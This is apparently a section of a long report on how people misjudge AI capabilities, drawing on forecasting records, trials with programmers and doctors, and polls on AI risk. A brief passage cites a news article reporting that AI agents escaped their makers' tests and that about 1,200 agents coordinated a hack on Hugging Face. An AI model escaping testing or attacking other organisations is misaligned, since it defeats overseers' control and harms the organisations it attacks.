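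The demand for understanding will soon be tested, because AI has started to do some of the explaining. McBurnett lists three developments within ten days of the announcement. Anthropic staff and Claude cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page exposition that three AI systems had written at his direction. Another mathematician and Claude wrote a readable 73-page account, stating exactly which steps they took on trust. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre for a talk by Jack Thorne, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Tao calls AI's record on explanation "decidedly mixed" because it dwells on trivial steps and hurries through the interesting ones, so these AI accounts may turn out to be poor. But if they help people understand the proof, anyone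 who said that understanding was what mattered should give AI some credit. Someone who replied that only human explanations count would be changing the standard.

A readable proof can also be wrong. At about the same time, Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page manuscript in which he claimed to have proved the hypothesis without AI. About ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. They also showed that the whole argument rested on a step equivalent to the hypothesis.

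The public record contains a great deal of grief, anger at companies and argument about values, but very little denial that AI can prove theorems. Cutts found people on social media who said that the proof wasn't a proof because no human could understand it, though few of them may have been professionals. The record also leaves out mathematicians who have said nothing, and nobody seems to have surveyed the profession about what AI can do. Mathematics may also be unusual, because a proof that a computer can check leaves little room for the motivated reasoning Kunda described. There should be more room for it in professions where results are harder to measure.

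### Programmers who overrated AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced developers brought 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards believed it had done so by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer when they could use it.

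The developers therefore made the opposite mistake to denial, although AI threatens their jobs as much as anybody's. They may have wanted the tools to work because AI can make a tedious task more pleasant, or they may have misjudged how much time had passed because watching a program write code takes less effort than writing it. The trial doesn't show which explanation is right. It is also weak evidence that AI couldn't write code, because it measured whether AI was useful to experts on projects they already knew.

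Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, and it reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now finished tasks about 18 per cent faster with AI, though the plausible range was from 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. New recruits were about 4 per cent faster, with a range from 15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower. METR thought these estimates were probably too low because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it.

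The 19 per cent slowdown was the best evidence available in the summer of 2025, so it was reasonable for sceptics to cite it then. Anyone who cites it at the end of 2026 as a description of current AI, without mentioning the follow-up, either is choosing the result they like or hasn't kept up.

### Doctors who do both

Medicine has better evidence of professionals rating AI lower. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave chest X-rays and written diagnostic advice to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors with less experience reading them. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers presented some of it as coming from an AI. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought an AI had given it, but the less experienced doctors didn't.

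A threat to professional identity would produce this pattern, because reading X-rays is central to a radiologist's job and only a small part of the other doctors' jobs. But radiologists are also more likely to have used weak AI products, and a bad experience with one would produce the same pattern. Both explanations also fit the experienced forecasters in Logg and colleagues' study, who relied on an algorithm less than lay people did. To separate the explanations, researchers could show radiologists a system's record on recent cases before they rate its advice. If the radiologists still rated the advice lower, experience with older products would be a less convincing explanation.

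The ratings were also a poor guide to what the doctors did. Doctors who received wrong advice made worse diagnoses whether they thought it came from a person or an AI. This included the radiologists, who had rated advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar combination of errors when radiologists saw the predictions of a real AI system. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, which on its own would look like denial. But they also treated the prediction as independent of what they had seen. If a radiologist and an AI both suspect pneumonia because of the same shadow, a radiologist who takes the AI's prediction as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. Wounded pride might explain why radiologists gave the AI too little weight,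 but not why they counted the same evidence twice. On average, access to the AI didn't make their diagnoses more accurate.

Doctors may also fail to benefit from AI because they don't know how to use it. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors may have dismissed its suggestions because they preferred their own. However, the researchers had written careful prompts for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors got no training in prompting it. The cases also came with the relevant facts already gathered, and gathering them is much of a doctor's work with real patients. A doctor who reads about the trial therefore has good reason to doubt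 that GPT-4 could replace her on a ward, but much less reason to doubt that it could diagnose a written case.

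## Expert forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts are easier to score than a radiologist's opinion that an AI gives poor advice. Someone who writes in 2022 that AI has a 2 per cent chance of doing a certain thing by 2025 has committed to that claim before anybody knows the answer, and can't reinterpret it afterwards.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, asked 169 people about threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI or climate change. Others were superforecasters, who had some of the best records in earlier contests on politics and world events. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to four AI results that came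 true.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. But both groups overestimated green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

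Wishful thinking could explain both errors, if forecasters hoped for clean energy and feared AI. However, the specialists expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about carbon capture. Specialists seem to expect a lot of the technology they know best.

### What one miss is worth

Forecasters usually measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a single yes-or-no question it is

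Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose one person gave an event a 2 per cent chance, another gave it 10 per cent, and it happened. Their scores are

(0.02 − 1)² = 0.9604

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

Both scores are very poor. Someone who guessed 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. If the event had not happened, the scores would have been 0.0004 and 0.01, and both forecasters would have looked excellent.

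A single miss is weak evidence against a forecaster, because events with a 2 per cent chance happen about once in every fifty tries. If one forecaster gave an event a 2 per cent chance and another gave it 10 per cent, its occurrence favours the second forecast by a likelihood ratio of 5, which is too little to discredit the first forecaster. Repeated misses are much stronger evidence. If a forecaster gives each of ten unrelated events a 10 per cent chance, and the forecasts are sound, the chance that five or more happen is only about 1 in 600.

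Multiplying the probabilities of the four events is valid only if the events are unrelated. For the superforecasters, the product is 1 in 32,000, compared with about 1 in 500 for the specialists. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved. If nothing else had mattered, the superforecasters would have made only one mistake, about something they gave roughly a 1 in 43 chance. The truth is somewhere in between, so it helps to look at forecasts that other people made in other years.

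### Newer forecasts from LEAP

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters for predictions. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that most of the panel's forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies say about superintelligence. Many of the panel's questions extend to 2030 or 2040, but a few already have at least a partial answer.

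In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14 per cent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them, but the median forecast for reaching 33 per cent was still nearly five years too late.

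LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics that include the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert and the median superforecaster each gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that doesn't by itself show that the forecasts were badly wrong, because the question follows the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize rules, which include a two-year wait. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2 per cent for 2027 because of that wait, but 40 per cent for 2030. Some of the low forecasts may therefore reflect the prize rules rather than doubts about AI's mathematical ability.

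Other forecasts about the same problems are harder to excuse. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in December 2059. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve any Millennium problem that year. He writes that forecasters have underestimated AI every year, and that methods that work well in other fields seem to fail for AI, though some experts don't think there is anything to explain.

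### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and her colleagues have run the best-known surveys of AI researchers. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017), they contacted everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. Grace's team asked them about 32 milestones and about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

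*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares surveys of AI researchers from before and after ChatGPT's release. In 2022, the researchers as a group gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2060. In 2023, they moved that date to 2047. If the 2023 forecast is closer to the truth, AI researchers were underestimating the technology in 2022.

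The dates have not always moved closer. When other researchers resurveyed some of the respondents to Grace's first survey in 2019, their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) notes that the group was so small that the shift could have been due to chance. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) had earlier reported a date for even odds between 2040 and 2050, using a different question and different respondents. The 2023 answer falls within that range.

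An honest forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of his next revision. If he knows he will give an earlier date next year, he should give it now. A long series of revisions in one direction is a sign of bias. These surveys contain only one large move towards earlier dates and one doubtful move towards later ones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at the 32 milestones and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall.

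### Forecasters with something to lose

If people underrate AI to protect themselves, those with the most at stake should underrate it most. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than experts did, even on winning a mathematics medal, which posed no threat to their trade. By spring 2026, they expected faster progress than the experts. LEAP's median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert. Superforecasters also revised their views more readily than people defending a cherished belief usually do. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

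Superforecasters have a stake in whether AI can forecast. Good Judgment, a company that certifies superforecasters, has argued that the best approach is to combine them with AI. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the word "bullish" as a description of what superforecasters had told LEAP about AI beating them on a forecasting test. The company had a commercial reason to object, but readers can compare its account with the full survey.

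In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he wrote that the models were close, and that machines able to solve open mathematical problems had undermined one of his reasons for doubt. He has worked with an AI forecasting company, which may also have given him a reason to welcome the change. Ten human professionals still finished ahead of the ten best bots in a contest over the summer of 2026, but *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the lead far too small to rule out chance.

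According to Alexander, AI systems that make forecasts have also underestimated AI, as Claude did with the Riemann hypothesis. Wounded pride can't easily explain this. These systems could have absorbed human wishes from the writing they learned from, but a simpler explanation is that they make the same mistakes about trends that people do.

We can't infer much about illustrators or translators from these forecasts. Forecasters know they will be scored, which gives them what Kunda calls an accuracy goal, and many of them enjoy being right more than they care about the subject. Their record is useful mainly as a baseline, because underrating AI in 2022 by as much as the superforecasters did is not a sign of motivated denial.

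### Ability, money and public opinion

Forecasters might accept what AI can do and still resist the idea that it will change the economy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* makes a comparison possible. The 421 people in the survey were unusually confident about AI. Half of them expected machines that could outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These were some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025:

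| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

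They were roughly right about AI's abilities, with errors on both sides. They underestimated its revenue by nearly half, and overestimated how much it would worry the public. People who expected AI to transform the world had no obvious wish for AI companies to earn less. Epoch AI suggests that many assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, when it grew nearly fivefold, and that the starting figure in the survey was already out of date. (Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness, since customers can pay for something that disappoints them.)

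The low forecast for Cybench also had an explanation other than motivated denial. Many respondents thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish a score that made their models look dangerous, so they were predicting what companies would publish as well as what models could do.

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds a similar divide in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves and then become agents, but mostly wrong about politics and culture. Technical trends are easier to extend, and he had no reason to want good forecasts on one subject and bad ones on the other.

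### Forecasts that were too high

Many people have expected too much of AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI methods, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Radiologists were still working long after that. In 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. According to the estimate LEAP gave its panel, driverless cars of any make provided about 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024.

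AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as a miss, along with three predictions about 2025: that AI would be smarter than any human (Musk), that it would write 90 per cent of code (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive), and that AI agents would join the workforce (Sam Altman). Of the five predictions the site had settled by September 2026, the only correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematics Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought very unlikely.

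The site's success rate of one in five comes from a collection of the "loudest" predictions, which are rarely cautious. The tournament and LEAP report medians, which remove extreme opinions on both sides. Comparing famous people's misses with a panel's therefore can't show which kind of error is more common.

Most of the overestimates were about AI taking over work, which depends on regulators, employers and customers as well as on what AI can do. Even if Hinton had been right about how well AI would read X-rays, he could still have been wrong about radiologists' jobs. Mayland thinks AI gains abilities quickly but people put them to use slowly, and he expected driverless cars to provide only 2.2 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert expected 7.3 per cent.

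People who sell AI have a clear motive to promise early dates. A reader of *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that company heads are "outrageously motivated" to do so. But dismissing their forecasts completely would have been a mistake. At the beginning of 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Mayland says that his own forecast depended most on how seriously he took this remark. Less than two years after Hassabis made it, a rival company's AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of the Millennium problems.

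Enthusiasts with no product to sell can also overestimate AI progress. Three staff members of the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, finished in the top 41 of 413 respondents in the 2025 survey. According to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, each of them overestimated progress on the questions where they did worst.

### Ordinary reasons for low forecasts

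Steady doubling is easy to underestimate. When LEAP's experts forecast that AI would manage 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, at 80 per cent reliability, the figure in April was about an hour and a half. Their forecast is what one gets by assuming that it doubles every seven months:

1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) ≈ 3.4 hours

where 8.4 is the number of months left in the year. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at about three and a half months, for tasks that models complete half the time. The same sum with that figure gives

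1.5 × 2^(8.4/3.5) ≈ 7.9 hours

That is within the six to nine hours that METR-based estimates gave by late 2026. The experts had expected AI to keep improving, but in effect at half its recent speed. Forecasts of computing power contain the same kind of error. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* describes an analysis showing that two influential models of AI progress used too low a figure for yearly growth in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently programs use it. A forecaster who assumes that something triples every year when it actually grows sixfold will be too low by a factor of 2 after one year and 16 after four.

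Caution usually helps forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Anyone who learned to forecast on such questions would have learned to distrust dramatic change. Extending the current trend can correct for this, and a rule that did so also performed at least as well as the individuals in the tournament. But trends can change too. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), on Redwood Research's blog, reported a shift towards expecting slower progress, after a year without the unusually fast progress its writer had thought plausible. Several models in a row then exceeded those expectations.

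Some of the surprise was probably unavoidable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. The few people who did predict it, such as Ray Kurzweil, gave dates so precise that he couldn't believe they had a sound method.

People who write forecasting questions tend to pick tests that AI is bad at, because there is little point in asking about a test it has nearly mastered. If developers then concentrate on those tests, scores can rise faster than AI's general abilities.

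The timing of when questions resolve makes the record look even more one-sided. If AI reaches a milestone early, the forecasts are immediately shown to be too low, but if it is late, the question stays open until the deadline and the delay gets little coverage. The LiveCodeBench forecast for 2030 failed within weeks, but a forecast for 2030 that is much too high may not be proven wrong until the end of that year. An older set of questions, which had more time to run, gave a different impression. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) cites a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress to be faster than it was.

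## Effects on risk perception and policy

People use their view of what AI can do to judge how dangerous it is, so underrating AI can do more harm than spoiling a forecast. The simplest version of the calculation is

chance of harm = chance that AI becomes capable × chance of harm if it does

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will be able to shut down the national power grid within ten years, and a 30 per cent chance that, if it can, somebody will use it to do so. She should put the risk of such an attack at 3 per cent. If the evidence supports a 60 per cent chance that AI will gain the ability, the risk is 18 per cent, and she has underestimated it sixfold even if she is right about how attackers behave.

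This error could change her decision. Suppose that protecting the grid would cost £1 billion and prevent £10 billion of damage. At a risk of 3 per cent, protection saves £300 million on average, so it isn't worth the money. At 18 per cent, it saves £1.8 billion, so it is. An official who overrates AI makes the opposite mistake and spends £1 billion to save £300 million.

Someone can consider the risk of an AI-enabled attack low without denying AI's capabilities. A person who thinks AI has a 60 per cent chance of gaining the necessary ability, and a 5 per cent chance of being used for an attack if it does, would put the risk at 3 per cent.

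The simple calculation also leaves out the harm that AI can do by being bad at its job. A man who gives AI only a 10 per cent chance of becoming capable may think there is a 20 per cent chance of serious harm if it doesn't, because hospitals and courts will rely on it anyway. If he also sees a 30 per cent chance of harm from capable AI, his total is

(0.10 × 0.30) + (0.90 × 0.20) = 0.21

If he became 60 per cent sure that AI would be capable, the total would be

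(0.60 × 0.30) + (0.40 × 0.20) = 0.26

His overall level of worry hardly changes, but what he worries about does. At 21 per cent he mostly fears incompetent AI, so he will want rules about where hospitals may use it. At 26 per cent he mostly fears capable AI, so he has more reason to want rules about what companies may build.

### What experts disagree about

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens humanity's existence. Guests on opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. They mostly made different forecasts or had different ideas about what would cause what. This suggests that capability denial is not the main reason experts dismiss the danger, because if it were, optimists and pessimists should disagree about what AI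 can do now.

The AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks people overstate the danger of AI, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent machine forever. According to Koçak and colleagues, the two agree about the present state of the technology and how bad extinction would be, but disagree about how fast AI will gain new capabilities and whether people could recover from a failure.

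One of LeCun's reasons for being calm about AI risk depends on AI being very capable. He expects people to have AI assistants at least as smart as any system that tries to manipulate them, and thinks the assistants will block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

The study covers only what guests said, not why they said it. Wishful thinking is also hard to detect in a forecast, because nobody can yet check whether the forecast is right. People who discuss AI on a technology podcast are unusually well informed, so the public's views could differ from theirs.

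### Dislike, disbelief and worry

Some people who worry about AI's dangers fear that public hostility to AI will make the public complacent about them. They argue that the horn effect leads people who dislike AI to believe that it doesn't work, and so to laugh at the idea that it could threaten anyone's life. Politicians and AI companies would then face less pressure to make it safe. Businesses that know their customers hate AI may also withhold it or offer only the cheapest kind, so those customers see little that would change their minds.

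Even people who make this argument admit the evidence is weak. Some of it comes from social media, where users dismiss genuine videos of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated. But some robot videos are computer-generated, and a person who thinks AI can fake a convincing video of a robot doing kung fu believes AI is fairly capable.

American polls suggest that disbelief in AI's capabilities hasn't prevented widespread concern about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly chosen participants, all of which found more negative views of AI than positive ones. In Pew's survey, 52 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by only about two to one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026)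 reports that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast that September, while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly.

Many Americans also say they worry about the most extreme risk. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38 per cent were very concerned, and 35 per cent somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A person can reasonably be somewhat concerned about this even if they put the risk at only one in a hundred. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gives a lower figure from the same month, though still a majority.

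Liberals are also now more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, even though commentators mostly accuse the left of denying AI's abilities. If denial prevents worry, liberals should worry less. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45 to 44 per cent.

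Left-wing magazines have published warnings as well as dismissals. In September 2026 The Nation, one of the four that Kagan-Kans quoted for belittling chatbots, published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026). The article described a summer in which AI agents had escaped from their makers' tests and hacked other organisations. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had coordinated an attack on Hugging Face, a technology company. Futrelle noted that the agents weren't superhumanly intelligent, but were well coordinated and very persistent.

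These polls don't show that the same people both doubt AI's abilities and fear it. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, 29 per cent of Americans said that AI thinks worse than the average person. That figure and Quinnipiac's 73 per cent add up to 102 per cent, so if the same people had answered both questions, as few as 2 per cent could have held both views. A pollster would have to ask both questions in one survey to find out how many people do.

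A person could hold both views, because Quinnipiac asked about *future* AI, which someone may fear while thinking little of present AI. Some harmful uses of AI, such as bank fraud, also don't require a highly capable system. When Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about AI agents acting on their own, 52 per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents.

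People may also agree with anything bad a pollster says about AI. Someone angry about data centres might tell one interviewer that AI is useless and another that it could kill everyone, meaning both times that he dislikes AI. The second answer would then be poor evidence that he has thought about the risk.

A few people seem to combine doubt with a lack of worry. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) sorted Swedish respondents into groups by their expectations. The largest group, nearly half of respondents, was optimistic about AI's benefits and only modestly concerned about its risks. The smallest was sceptical or indifferent about whether AI would transform society, for better or worse. Motivated denial may explain this group's views, but the study suggests its members may simply have been less informed about AI or less convinced that it mattered.

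The argument also starts from a dislike of AI, which is less common outside the United States. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults felt positive than negative about AI in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed.

### Trusting a smarter machine

People who believe AI is capable might find its intelligence reassuring, though the argument so far assumes they will fear it more. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) found that people expect a more intelligent AI to be more moral.

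In the five main studies, British participants read about a fictional system called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. Some read that experts had rated OmegaAI's intelligence as extremely high, and others read that experts had rated it as very low. In other versions, OmegaAI began with very low intelligence and then a breakthrough in machine learning drastically increased it. Participants rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected it to be.

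When Myers and Everett asked about motives, participants expected a smarter system to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. Many AI safety researchers would call this a mistake because they accept the *orthogonality thesis*, developed by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Stuart Armstrong, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. People could still reasonably expect a smarter system to know more about morality, for example by predicting better which actions would hurt someone.

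The participants had some basis for their view, because today's more capable models tend to match human moral judgements better. Myers and Everett attribute this to the effort developers put into training models to behave well, which a developer in a hurry could skip.

If people think a more capable AI is also kinder, news of its abilities may not raise their estimate of the risk at all. They would raise the chance that AI becomes capable, but lower the chance of harm if it does. The results for trust fit this idea much better than the results for danger:

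| Study | What participants read or judged | Trust in the AI | Perceived danger from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Experts' optimistic or pessimistic accounts of how intelligent AI will become | Higher with optimistic account | Higher with optimistic account |
| 1a | An AI of high or low intelligence | Higher for the intelligent AI | No difference |
| 1b | An AI before and after a leap in intelligence | Rose | Did not fall |
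| 2a | As in 1a, with intelligence defined as skill at achieving goals | Higher for the intelligent AI | No difference |
| 2b | As in 1b, with the same definition as 2a | Rose | Fell slightly |
| 3 | How far a leap in intelligence would change an AI | Expected to rise | Expected to rise |

Perceived danger fell in only one case, by just 0.17 standard deviations, and the Bayes factor was about 1, which is no evidence either way. In two other pilot studies, a leap in the AI's intelligence made it seem more dangerous. So believing that AI is intelligent reliably makes people trust it more, but there is little evidence that it makes them less afraid.

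In study 3, people expected the same leap in capability to make the AI both more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (by 0.46). These expectations can be consistent, since the skill that makes a surgeon safer to trust with an operation also makes the surgeon better able to harm someone.

Participants in study 1a were told to assume that the experts' ratings were entirely correct. The result therefore shows what people conclude once they accept that an AI is intelligent, not whether evidence of its abilities would persuade someone who doubts them. No one in these studies watched a real AI do anything.

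### Showing people what AI can do

A better test would let people watch or use a real AI, then measure what they think it can do, how much they worry and which rules they support. Nobody seems to have measured all three together, but some experiments have done part of this.

The lie-detection experiment showed that experience can change beliefs about ability. Hou and colleagues' experiment suggests that people can also become more worried about AI without coming to see it as more capable. An article about AI's dangers made participants more pessimistic about its effect on society, but apparently no more likely to expect it to replace human work.

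Surveys of people who already use AI are harder to interpret. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that Americans' concern about AI was related to whether they had used a tool such as ChatGPT, but also to their trust in science, their gender and whether they favoured caution or unrestricted innovation. Any of these other factors could affect who tries ChatGPT. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports Gallup's finding that wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. This counts against the idea that familiarity alone calms people, but wealthy countries differ from others in many ways besides chatbot use.

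Research on support for AI regulation has mostly examined causes other than beliefs about what AI can do. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used trust and perceived risk to predict which Americans would support slowing AI down or banning some advanced kinds. It also accounted for politics, education and how often people encountered AI, but not for beliefs about AI's abilities. In Germany, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and whether they thought existing policy was adequate. Some people may therefore oppose a new AI law because they think existing laws are good enough, whatever they believe about AI.

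How long a demonstration's effect lasts is also unknown. Hou and colleagues had people read the articles and give their opinions in the same sitting. An alarmed reader may forget about it within days, or may talk it over with friends and become more alarmed.

Polling in 2026 allows a rough test of longer-lasting effects. In March, before the public learned about the rogue agents, 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good. In late September, after weeks of reports about what the agents had done, 53 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share who expected more good was 34 per cent both times.

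The reports may still have had an effect, since people can decide that AI is more dangerous to the world without expecting it to make their own daily lives worse. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53 per cent of Democrats, 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. But some opinions about AI evidently didn't change after a summer of evidence that AI agents could break into other people's computers.

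### What voters want and officials do

Few Americans see no need for AI regulation, which suggests that capability denial is not weakening public support for it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 91 per cent of Americans thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI. Eighty-six per cent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent said they should not. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and another 47 per cent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

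Some of this support has little to do with AI's abilities. Seventy-four per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and a person who distrusts a company may want it regulated regardless of how capable its product is.

Denial could still weaken demand for regulation by making people care less about it. Hardly any Americans named technology as the country's main problem at the end of 2025. A voter who thinks AI is overrated might readily agree that it needs guardrails but vote based on grocery prices, though a voter who thinks AI is extremely capable might do the same if they can't afford groceries.

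Clear cases of officials dismissing an AI capability against good evidence are hard to find. Officials who oppose restrictions can do so for reasons that assume AI is powerful. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he is concerned that China would gain an advantage, a concern that makes sense only if AI works. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, also treats AI as powerful but wants to "pump the brakes" until there are mandatory safeguards and a system of testing.

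An official's public reason may not be his real one. He may privately think the warnings are science fiction but talk about China because it is more tactful. To show capability denial, one would need evidence that he had seen a good test of a particular ability, rejected it without a good reason, and made a decision that depended on rejecting it.

The opposite error, acting on exaggerated claims, could do just as much harm. If a health ministry had followed Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, its hospitals would have run short of them while waiting for machines to take over. The American government's use of AI to search foreign students' social media may be a real case of officials trusting a tool too much. But if the aim is the intimidation that Blix and Glimmer describe, officials may not have been deceived about the tool's accuracy.

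### Powerful AI and slow change

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect advanced AI to be transformative, but think that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit its effects more than AI's own progress will. They reject the assumption, common in AI policy debates, that anyone who expects powerful AI must also expect it to transform society very quickly.

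Kapoor and colleagues explain their position with a chart that separates how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society from how seriously that person takes the obstacles that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but not the obstacles, for instance when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously. A person who denies AI's capabilities could also predict slow change, which makes the two views easy to confuse, but they lead to different responses when a model does something new. The denier has to explain the result away, while Kapoor and colleagues can accept it and ask how long hospitals will take to use it.

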